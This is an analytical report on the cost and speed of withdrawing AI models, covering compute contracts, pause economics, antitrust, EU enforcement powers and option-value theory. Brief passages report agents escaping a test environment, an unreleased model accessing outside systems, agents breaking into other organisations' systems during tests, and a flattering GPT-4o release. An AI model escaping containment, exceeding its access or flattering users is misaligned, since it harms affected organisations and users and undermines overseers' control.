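OpenAI had planned to get computing directly from Nscale in Narvik, in northern Norway. Microsoft took over the lease instead, and OpenAI was to rent computing there from Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which draws on the Financial Times. The computers would be in the same place and might do the same work, so the main change was who had promised to pay the rent. One person told the Financial Times that Microsoft was the better tenant because it was "more creditworthy". Broadcom seems to have had a similar preference, as The Information reported that Broadcom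 would finance production of OpenAI's chips only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of them.

Microsoft began renting computers from Oracle in 2023 to run conversational search in Bing. In recent months it declined to renew the deal and began switching off the rented capacity, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). The older Nvidia chips no longer met its needs. A company that lets a contract expire owes nothing afterwards, but it has to wait for the end date, which for Anthropic's contract with Amazon is nearly ten years away. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) adds that Microsoft's newer agreements with Oracle will probably continue.

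Oracle told investors in September that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use and that it had renewed or resold every GPU contract that ended in the previous quarter. It is unclear whether those GPUs include the machines Microsoft gave up, or who uses those machines now.

Nvidia and OpenAI scaled down a deal before it became a contract. In September 2025 they announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The systems would draw at least 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In early 2026 Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI as part of an ordinary funding round. The letter was only a plan, so no finished data centre changed hands. Nvidia could sell the chips to other buyers, including the cloud companies that rent computers to OpenAI.

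OpenAI also put a British data-centre project on hold, and this time no other tenant has been reported. The company blamed regulation and energy costs. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the only change was in "the financing environment for OpenAI". A company that pulls out before a data centre is built can reduce how much computing power is built. Once the data centre exists, its owner has a strong incentive to find somebody else to use the machines.

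One company's exit from a contract need not reduce the computing power in use. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers in the quarter before its September call, nearly three times as many as in the previous quarter. SpaceX told the American financial regulator that if Anthropic left, its capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. A developer that gave up computers out of worry about AI might be handing them to a less worried rival. It could still have good reasons to leave, such as saving money or keeping its own model offline, but it could not expect to reduce the world's computing power by leaving.

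### Why fixed payments make a pause expensive

Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month from a model. It pays $2.5 billion a month for computers and another $0.25 billion for things that vary with use, such as extra electricity and customer support. That leaves a profit of $0.25 billion.

If the developer pauses the model for a month, it loses $3 billion of revenue and saves $0.25 billion of running costs, a net loss of $2.75 billion. If it could also cancel the computers for that month, it would save another $2.5 billion, and its net loss would be $0.25 billion, the profit it would otherwise have made. The fixed contract therefore makes a pause for the same fault eleven times as expensive.

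In general, the cost of a pause is

*L = R − V − sF*

where *R* is the lost revenue, *V* the running costs saved, *F* the fixed payment for computers, and *s* the share of that payment the developer can get back by cancelling or reselling. With no way out, *s* is 0. With a full right to cancel it is 1. If the developer recovers half of the payment, the month costs it $1.5 billion.

A manager who thinks only about the future should still count the lost $2.75 billion, because pausing makes the company that much poorer. Counting it is different from the sunk-cost mistake of carrying on because of money already spent. For a company that considers only its own finances, a fault that would be worth $1 billion to avoid justifies a pause under the flexible contract but not under the fixed one.

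The invented company's very thin profit makes the contrast larger. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company with $3 billion of revenue would spend $1.74 billion on computing. If its running costs matched the invented company's, cancelling the computing would cut the loss from $2.75 billion to about $1 billion. Even that overstates the difference for a single model, because Anthropic uses part of its computing for research and other models and could continue to do so. For instance, its older models kept working and bringing in revenue during the 19-day pause of Fable 5.

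Other costs fall outside the monthly sum. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, but it can defer the part tied to revenue targets for the previous 12 months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded such targets. Pausing one model for a month might not change that, but a long pause of its main products could reduce both its revenue and its access to new financing while it still had to pay for idle computers. Amazon's additional financing of up to $15 billion arrives in steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding even if it doubts that it should.

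### Moving or reselling idle computers

Fixed payments matter less if a developer can use the computers for something else. The same AI chips can be used to answer customers, train a new model or test an old one for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic has spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. When it pauses a model, it could load others onto those machines fairly quickly and give its safety researchers more computing power than they have ever had.

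This would be a real benefit, but the hypothetical developer would still be $2.75 billion worse off in cash, with $2.5 billion of computing to use for research. The value of that computing depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it had already planned to rent machines for the same research, it saves the rent, provided it can cancel the other contract. If it had no such plans, the computing may be worth much less than it cost, because researchers need time to design experiments and few safety teams could make good use of a large company's main computers at a few days' notice. The developer might also be tempted to use the computers to train a more capable successor, and the pause would then speed up its next model even though it slowed sales.

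Computing power could be resold at high prices in 2026. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said in September that every GPU contract ending in the previous quarter had been renewed or resold for 20% more than the original price. Most of those chips were at least four years old. If the hypothetical developer could resell its computing power at a 20% premium, *s* would be 1.2 and pausing would leave it $0.25 billion better off than running the model.

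No developer should count on that. Magouyrk had reason to reassure investors that old chips keep their value, although he was describing contracts that Oracle had signed. More importantly, Oracle can offer a customer the machines for years, while a developer in the middle of a pause can offer them for only a few weeks unless it is willing to do without them afterwards. A longer lease would probably bring a better price, but the developer would have to wait longer to bring its own model back. It also needs a contract that allows it to sublet, and the most likely buyers are its competitors.

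The evidence on how chips age is mixed. Microsoft gave up its Oracle machines because the chips were too old for what it wanted, while Oracle's other customers were paying more for chips of a similar age. A chip that is too slow for the newest model may still be good enough for a smaller one. A frontier developer is therefore likely to outgrow its chips before the rest of the market does, and then has to rely on somebody else wanting them. The lenders in the reported $36 billion deal did not want to rely on that alone, so Broadcom was to support the chips' remaining value at the end of the lease, at least for the safest part of the debt.

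Oracle's premium also came from a shortage, as LeMagIT points out, so it may not last. If one developer paused its models for six months in a market like September 2026's, it could probably resell much of its computing at a good price. But if governments stopped every frontier model over the same fault, all the developers would be trying to resell their computing at once, and the companies most able to use it would be under the same order.

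## Why the order to reverse comes late

A developer can cut off a hosted model within hours of deciding to, so most of the reversal time may pass before anyone gives the order. Sometimes nobody has noticed the fault. In other cases people know about it but hesitate, because they are unsure how serious it is or would lose too much by acting on it.

### The burden of proof

A company will usually launch a model if its tests have found nothing seriously wrong, but it usually wants evidence of a serious problem before withdrawing one. In many cases the evidence falls between these two standards, so the model stays in use. OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. The same unease would hardly have justified a rollback a week later. OpenAI rolled the model back once the flattery was plain in ordinary use.

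European law has a similar imbalance. A developer can launch a model in the EU without the European Commission's permission, but the Commission must have legal grounds to remove it.

It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before withdrawing a model, because people rely on it once it is in use and many alarms are false. If suspicion were enough, a rival or an irritated official could get a model withdrawn on very little evidence. But waiting for proof works well only when the harm builds slowly and can be repaired. If one misuse could be catastrophic, there may be no proof until the damage occurs.

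The developer also holds most of the evidence for a withdrawal, even though it has the most to lose from one. It has the test results and the records of what people asked, while outsiders mostly have anecdotes.

One remedy is to require developers to prove that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, recommends this for the whole industry. A developer whose model could help people make biological weapons, for example, should have a strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. If somebody found a flaw in the argument, the developer would have to fix it or restrict the model, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic does not promise to follow this standard itself regardless of what its competitors do.

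### Who loses from a withdrawal

When a developer withdraws a model, the people who lose from it know immediately, but those who gain may never find out. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested at once, and the next day the company promised to bring it back. A hospital that escapes a cyberattack because a developer withdrew a model has no reason to know it was in danger or to thank the developer.

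A company that would bear only part of the harm from a faulty model has to be surer of the fault before withdrawing the model is in its own interest. Suppose that a withdrawal would cost the company $1 billion and, if the suspected fault is real, prevent $20 billion of harm. Counting everyone's losses, the company should withdraw the model if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. But if the company expects to bear only $4 billion of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the rest falls on other people, it gains from acting only above 25%. If it would also lose $1 billion of business to rivals during the withdrawal, the threshold rises to 50%.

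In general, the company gains from a withdrawal when the probability of the fault is above

*p = C / (bH)*

where *C* is what the withdrawal costs the company, *H* is the total harm it would prevent, and *b* is the share of that harm the company would bear. Fixed payments for computers raise *C*. Legal liability raises *b*, which makes an earlier withdrawal worthwhile.

These figures are invented, and they leave out what customers lose when a model is withdrawn. They still show that an order to reverse can come late even when everyone at the company is careful and honest about the odds, because those odds have to rise from 5% to 50% before the company's interest matches everyone else's.

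### Persisting with a failing decision

Managers may also wait because they made the original decision themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the classic experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a company. Half chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a previous executive had made this choice. Staw then gave the students five more years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two.

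| | The chosen division did badly | The chosen division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Somebody else had chosen it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

The table gives the average amount that students put into the chosen division the second time. The two groups who saw bad results had the same information, but the students who had made the first choice gave the division about $3.6 million more. This difference matters more than the increase after bad results, which is not a mistake in itself because a failing division might need more money.

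Later attempts to repeat the result have had limited success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into more promising projects. A preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their methods and predictions beforehand, found partial support for Staw (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025).

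The remedies are uncertain too. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Staw, compared ways of getting people to abandon a losing course, including judging them by how they decide rather than by the outcome. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials as closely as they could and did not find the same effects.

Staw also studied a real case with Jerry Ross, in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York, for about $75 million. It gave the plant up in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion, without ever putting it into commercial operation. Ross and Staw argued that the reasons for continuing changed over those 23 years. At first the plant looked like a good investment. Later its managers had defended it so often in public that retreat was embarrassing.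 By the end the company had spent so much on the plant that abandoning it without compensation risked bankruptcy. The company gave it up when New York State agreed to take the plant over and allow higher electricity prices.

Shoreham is a single extreme case, and researchers chose it because the company persisted for so long. But the last stage doesn't depend on the psychology that later experiments have struggled to reproduce. A company that would go bankrupt if it stopped has an ordinary financial reason to continue, and the state ended the project by changing that reason. Such incentives are a better-supported explanation for late reversals than stubbornness. Personal responsibility could still matter at AI companies, where the executives who approve a launch often also decide on a withdrawal. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety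 policy, make the final decision on both.

### Stopping alone

A company that withdraws a model while its rivals keep theirs available may lose customers permanently. The withdrawal may also fail to make anyone safer if those customers move to a rival's model with the same fault.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 because of a similar problem. Its first policy, from 2023, required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy dropped that general promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

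The current version, in force since July 2026, promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but it could stop waiting once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would delay until it matched them. In other circumstances, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing". If it decides to proceed mainly because other companies' models are just as risky, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk assessment.

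Anthropic's policy makes no firm promise for the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Its reasoning is stronger when applied to a long halt to all development than to the withdrawal of one faulty product, since Anthropic could still sell older models and do research during the 19 days without Fable 5. The argument is also convenient, because every company in a race can make it. To its credit, Anthropic is now more candid in the policy about what it would do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by somebody who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always have revised its promise, but accepts that the company had given people the impression that it was binding.

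Other companies' policies also deal mainly with launches. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that, as of March 2025, eight of twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment plans and seven had conditions for halting development. Several policies have changed since, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which was updated in April 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" dangerous abilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. A rule against launching too early is useful, but it doesn't specify how much new evidence should end a deployment the company has already approved.

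Companies sometimes pause despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its framework. In late September it paused training again after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune (2026). OpenAI did this without a matching promise from its rivals. But a training pause causes much less protest than withdrawing a released model, because customers have not yet used the model being trained.

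### Stopping together

Rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing to stop at the same time, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

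The subscribers accept that a company may slow down or stop alone and lose business to the others, but they argue that the law forbids companies from agreeing to prevent that loss. They would accept regulation or a government exemption. The lawsuit is so far only an allegation, and public statements of support are weaker evidence of a deal than a signed agreement would be. Even so, the lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about joint plans.

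Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

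Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that suppress competition. Another doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected that defence. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name the experts or count their answers. The lawyer Miller similarly concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

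An agreement to withdraw models with one specific fault until each company has fixed it should be easier to defend than a general slowdown, because it has a narrow purpose and a clear end. But the companies would need to settle it in advance. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed plan. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A company that first sought a letter after finding a dangerous fault could be waiting for lawyers while the model was still running.

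### What governments can order

The European Commission has an explicit power to remove a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the relevant text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to

- comply with certain duties under the Act (point a)
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU (point b)
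- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (point c)

The condition about serious concern applies only to point (b). Under a literal reading, the Commission needs a formal evaluation before it asks a developer to reduce a risk, but not before it asks the developer to withdraw the model. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal, because it is the harsher measure. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. Neither a request nor a fine could recover open weights that people have already downloaded.

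An evaluation can take several steps. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. To check whether a developer has obeyed the Act, it must also have requested information and found it insufficient. It may then appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights and everything the developer's employees can use, which would reduce the developer's control over the evidence.

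Article 5(3) of the same regulation lets the Commission act faster. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission could not use this power against a harmful model whose developer had obeyed every rule, but such cases should be rare because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

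The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 but had not ordered a withdrawal by early December. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations might open that month or in January.

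That pace does not prove that the Commission would be slow in an emergency. The break-ins had ended, and nobody has shown that withdrawing a public model would have prevented them. It is also unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. The Commission might reasonably want a strong first case, but companies will learn little about its emergency powers until it uses them.

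The United States acted much faster against Fable 5, using export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the Commerce Department issued the order on national-security grounds, and calls it the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Officials published no standard of proof that another developer could use to predict the next order. Export controls are also an indirect way to withdraw a model, since the order covered only foreign nationals.

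### Reversals ordered within days

Some orders have come quickly despite these obstacles. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours. OpenAI started rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after it began the release. The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch.

In each case, one company could stop distribution or access centrally, so nobody had to negotiate with other owners before giving the order. The faults were also easy to demonstrate. Crashed computers, Tay's offensive posts and absurdly flattering answers were obvious without a long study, and the researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could describe their method to officials.

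Reversing was also fairly easy. CrowdStrike could return to its previous rules, OpenAI to the previous GPT-4o, and Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8. Tay had no earlier version, but nobody needed it for work. All four products had been out for days at most, so few people had built anything on them. In the formula, *C* was small and *p* was already high.

OpenAI mistakenly shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time and took 25 days to restore it, even though it controlled that model just as completely. This suggests that a fault's visibility strongly affects how quickly a company reverses it. The shorter thinking was probably harder to spot than flattery, but it was probably also less harmful, which could explain some of the delay.

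The Fable 5 order differs from the others because Anthropic and its customers bore the losses, not the officials who gave it. The same was largely true of Trump when he ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude, since staff and contractors had to do the work. For someone in that position, *C* is close to zero, so even a small suspicion can seem enough to justify an order. Outside officials can therefore correct a company's tendency to wait too long, but they can also order a withdrawal that achieves little, as may have happened with Fable 5.

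These cases also can't show how quickly companies usually act, because all of them ended in a reversal. If a company discusses a suspected fault and decides to leave the model running, the public may never hear of it. A fair estimate would need a record of every fault that companies seriously suspected, including the ones they did nothing about.

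## Estimating the cost of reversal before committing

Before launch, a company can still limit the cost of a later withdrawal by signing a shorter contract, keeping the old system running or putting off the decision. If it waits for a crisis to estimate that cost, it has lost its best chance to reduce it. Each precaution also has a cost, so the company needs to know how expensive a reversal would have to be to justify it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly using examples such as forests, roads and factories.

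### Why a positive expected value is not enough

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the total, called the expected value, is positive, the project passes. Two papers showed that too many irreversible projects pass this test. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared developing a piece of land with preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

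The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument with a forest that a government could clear for farming now or later. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but it will learn the forest's value only in the second period. If it waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping the forest is worth 320 in total and clearing it 140. If the forest proves ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it 140. A government that waits can choose the better option in either case. If it promises at the start to keep the forest forever, it loses 80 whenever the forest proves ordinary. If it clears the forest at the start, it can never get the 320.

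Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. A government that learns first and then chooses gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, an average of 230. A government that has to fix its second-period choice in advance would keep the forest, for an average of 190. The information is therefore worth 40 to a government that has left the forest standing. In general, its value is

*E*[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*B*])

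where *A* and *B* are the later values of the two options and *E* means the average over possible futures. This can never be negative, because someone who learns first can always ignore the news and choose as before. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the same expression lies behind the theory of business investment that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book.

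Waiting also means giving up the first period's crops, so the OECD defines quasi-option value as the amount by which waiting beats the best immediate commitment. Anyone who has properly compared all the plans, including waiting, has already counted this amount. Some studies have mistakenly added it to the forest's value as an extra benefit.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how much a company can gain by delaying an investment it can't reverse. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will settle permanently at either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now has an expected value of $300, net of construction costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of $386, even though the company gives up a year's sales and has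 a 50% chance of building nothing.

If the company must build now or never, it should build. Because it can wait, it should build now only if the factory costs less than $642, even though the factory's future sales are worth $1,100. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the rule that a company should invest only when it would lose more by waiting than the information it could gain is worth.

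### A limit on the cost of reversal

Clearing a forest is close to irreversible, but an organisation can usually remove an AI system at some cost. The same reasoning then gives a limit on that cost. Suppose a system would bring an organisation a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but with probability *p* it has a fault that appears after the first. If the fault appears, the organisation can either remove the system at a cost of *R* and forgo the second benefit, or keep it and suffer a net loss of 60. If the organisation instead waits one period, it gives up the first benefit of 10 but learns whether the fault exists before deploying.

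Deploying now gains the first 10 for certain. If the fault appears, the organisation takes the cheaper way out and loses either *R* or 60, whichever is smaller. Deploying now is therefore better than waiting when

10 > *p* × min(*R*, 60)

The table shows the highest reversal cost at which this holds. The last column assumes that *R* starts at 5 and grows by 5 a month, as staff and software come to depend on the system.

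| Chance of the fault | Limit on *R* | When *R* reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, since even carrying on costs only 6 on average | Never |
| 20% | 50 | After 9 months |
| 40% | 25 | After 4 months |
| 50% | 20 | After 3 months |

The ordinary test, which checks only whether the expected value is positive, would miss these limits. If the chance of a fault is 20% and *R* is 60, deploying now has an expected value of 6: the first benefit of 10, plus 8 for the second period, minus 12 for the fault. This is positive, so the project passes. But waiting is worth 8, so the organisation should wait. The quasi-option value is 2.

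Slow detection alone can turn a good decision into a bad one. At a 20% chance of a fault, an organisation that would notice the fault within three months faces a reversal cost of 20 and is right to deploy. If noticing it took a year, *R* would grow to 65. Carrying on at a cost of 60 would then be cheaper than reversing, and the average loss of 12 would exceed the 10 gained by starting early. Better monitoring could make deployment worthwhile again without any change to the system. This simple version ignores the extra benefit the organisation collects in those months and the extra harm the fault does.

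### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that waiting would reveal the fault, but another month of OpenAI's tests might still have missed the flattery in GPT-4o. If an organisation would learn nothing by waiting, its alternative is not to deploy at all and to give up the benefits of both periods. At a 40% chance of a fault, the expected value of those benefits is 16, so the limit on *R* rises from 25 to 40. Before accepting the higher limit, the organisation should check whether a small pilot could reveal the fault.

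The rule can also lead a company to deploy too early or withdraw too late when other people suffer the harm. If the company would bear only 20 of the 60, its own average loss at a 20% chance of a fault would be at most 4, so it would deploy at once however much reversal cost. The economic study *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar bias in its model of land development, where private decision-makers invest more than is best for society.

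Often nobody knows *p*. Collingridge thought such probabilities were unknowable for a new technology, and experts who put the chance of a fault anywhere between 10% and 40% would get limits on *R* ranging from none to 25. It can help to start with the cost of reversal and work out how likely a fault can be before deploying now is a mistake. If a reversal would cost 40, deploying now is right only if the chance of a fault is below 25%. People who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree on whether it is below 25%. If they don't, waiting may also bring better information about the probabilities, as the OECD points out, although in this example it would still cost 10.

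Finally, delay can also be irreversible. In the OECD's example, a government that postpones expensive climate controls keeps its money free for other uses, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. A hospital that spends a year testing a useful diagnostic tool cannot go back and help that year's patients. The calculation should include these losses as a downside of waiting.

A rival's lead, if it is real, also favours deploying now. Pindyck mentions a company that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one. In the AI example, suppose waiting would let a rival take half of the second period's benefit. At a 20% chance of a fault, waiting would then cost 14 on average instead of 10. Since the fault costs at most 12 on average, the organisation should deploy now whatever the value of *R*. But a company can nearly always name a rival, so its managers should have to estimate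 this loss as carefully as the others. The loss may also matter much less to the public than to the company, because customers who get the same service from the rival lose little.

### When learning favours a larger commitment

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proved that someone who expects to know more next year should keep more options open this year when the choice is all or nothing and one of the options is final. New information is useless to someone who has already chosen the final option, so the prospect of better information can only make waiting more attractive. Publishing a model's weights is a choice of this kind. Epstein found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highways. The more the planner expects to learn before the next decision, the less land the planner should pave now.

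The result can go the other way when people choose how much to commit. In one of Epstein's examples, a person decides how much of their wealth to spend now. Spending is irreversible, but the prospect of earlier information does not always lead the person to spend less. In another, a company buys machines before it knows its product's price and hires workers afterwards. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give the condition for a standard version of this problem. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the company to buy fewer machines. If they can't, the company buys more, even though the purchase is irreversible, because with too few machines it could not take full advantage of a high price.

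Ordering more computing power lets a developer serve more customers but leaves it less money for other uses, so a small order and a large one each give up an option.

Narain and colleagues defend the older view, arguing that learning favours flexibility in most realistic cases, including some that Epstein counted as exceptions, and that the two genuine exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. But they reach this conclusion partly by redefining flexibility, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Everyone agrees about all-or-nothing choices. For choices of amount, a manager can't assume that the smaller commitment is more flexible, and has to consider what each would allow the company to do after good news and after bad.

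### How accurate the estimate has to be

Few organisations could estimate *p* and *R* precisely, but they may not need to. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, calculated how much a company loses by using a crude rule for when to invest. In his model, a company can invest at any time in a project whose value rises and falls unpredictably. For one typical project, the company should wait until the project is worth 1.63 times its cost, but any threshold between 1.35 and 2.12 times the cost preserves at least 90% of the value of being able to wait.

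The worst policy was to invest as soon as a project broke even, as the ordinary test recommends. Setting the threshold too high usually did less damage than setting it too low. McDonald also tested fixed rules, such as investing only when a project is worth one and a half times its cost, on a wide variety of projects. These rules generally kept at least half the value of being able to wait, and often as much as 90%.

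This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a rough estimate with a generous margin is much better than none. But the model leaves out some of what makes decisions about AI difficult. In the model, a company that waits loses only the income it would have earned in the meantime, and no rival can take its place. McDonald also warns that the range of good thresholds would be narrower if a project's income tended to return to a normal level.

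### Making the estimate

An insurer that is about to use a hosted model to write letters, search old policies and sort incoming claims should first list everything that would stop working without it. Banks in the EU already keep a register of their technology suppliers that could serve as a template. According to Projective Group's *The DORA Register of Information*, the register records how easily the bank could replace each critical supplier, whether it has an up-to-date exit plan, whether it could do the work itself and what would happen if the service stopped. The insurer also needs to look for indirect dependents. If the payments department's software reads the sorted claims, that department depends on the model even though nobody there uses it.

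Next, the insurer estimates how long each replacement would take. Suppose new letter templates would take two weeks and a new search tool one to two months. Replacing the claims-sorting system would take three to six months, because the insurer would have to test a new model on thousands of old claims and get it approved. The whole replacement takes three to six months if separate teams can do all three jobs at once, and longer if the same four engineers have to do everything. Estimates for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems ranged from a few months to 18 months, so a single figure would give false confidence.

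The insurer can then put prices on the reversal. The figures below are invented.

| Cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims by hand until the replacement works | 3 months at $200,000 | 6 months at $300,000 |
| Building and testing the replacement | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Minimum payments left on the old contract | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $1.4 million | $2.9 million |

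Adding up all the low figures and all the high ones can exaggerate the range, since the items rarely all go well or all go badly. The method is reasonable here because the costs are linked. A replacement that is hard to build costs more and also keeps people sorting claims by hand for longer. The table also shows where the insurer could save money. A clause that ended the minimum payments would save $500,000. Keeping a second model tested and ready might reduce the manual sorting to a few weeks and save more than that.

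The insurer should base its estimate on the conditions it will probably face when it finds a fault, which could be very different from those on launch day. If it checks a sample of rejected claims once a year, it may repeat the same mistake for nearly a year while other departments build on the model's output. An estimate based on the first week would then be far too low. The insurer also needs to redo the estimate when it adds a use for the model or when a new supplier appears.

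It should estimate residual harm separately. Suppose the model wrongly rejects some claims. The insurer can pay them after it finds the mistake, but some customers will have gone without a car or a working boiler for months. By then this harm has happened whether the insurer reverses or carries on, so it should not affect the choice between them. Before launch, however, the insurer can still avoid it by not deploying. Writing *H* for the harm done by the time the fault appears, the rule becomes

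10 > *p* × (*H* + min(*R*, 60))

If the chance of a fault is 20%, an *H* of 10 lowers the limit on *R* from 50 to 40. If *H* is above 50, waiting is better even if reversal costs nothing. *H* can be that high even for a hosted model that takes only an hour to switch off.

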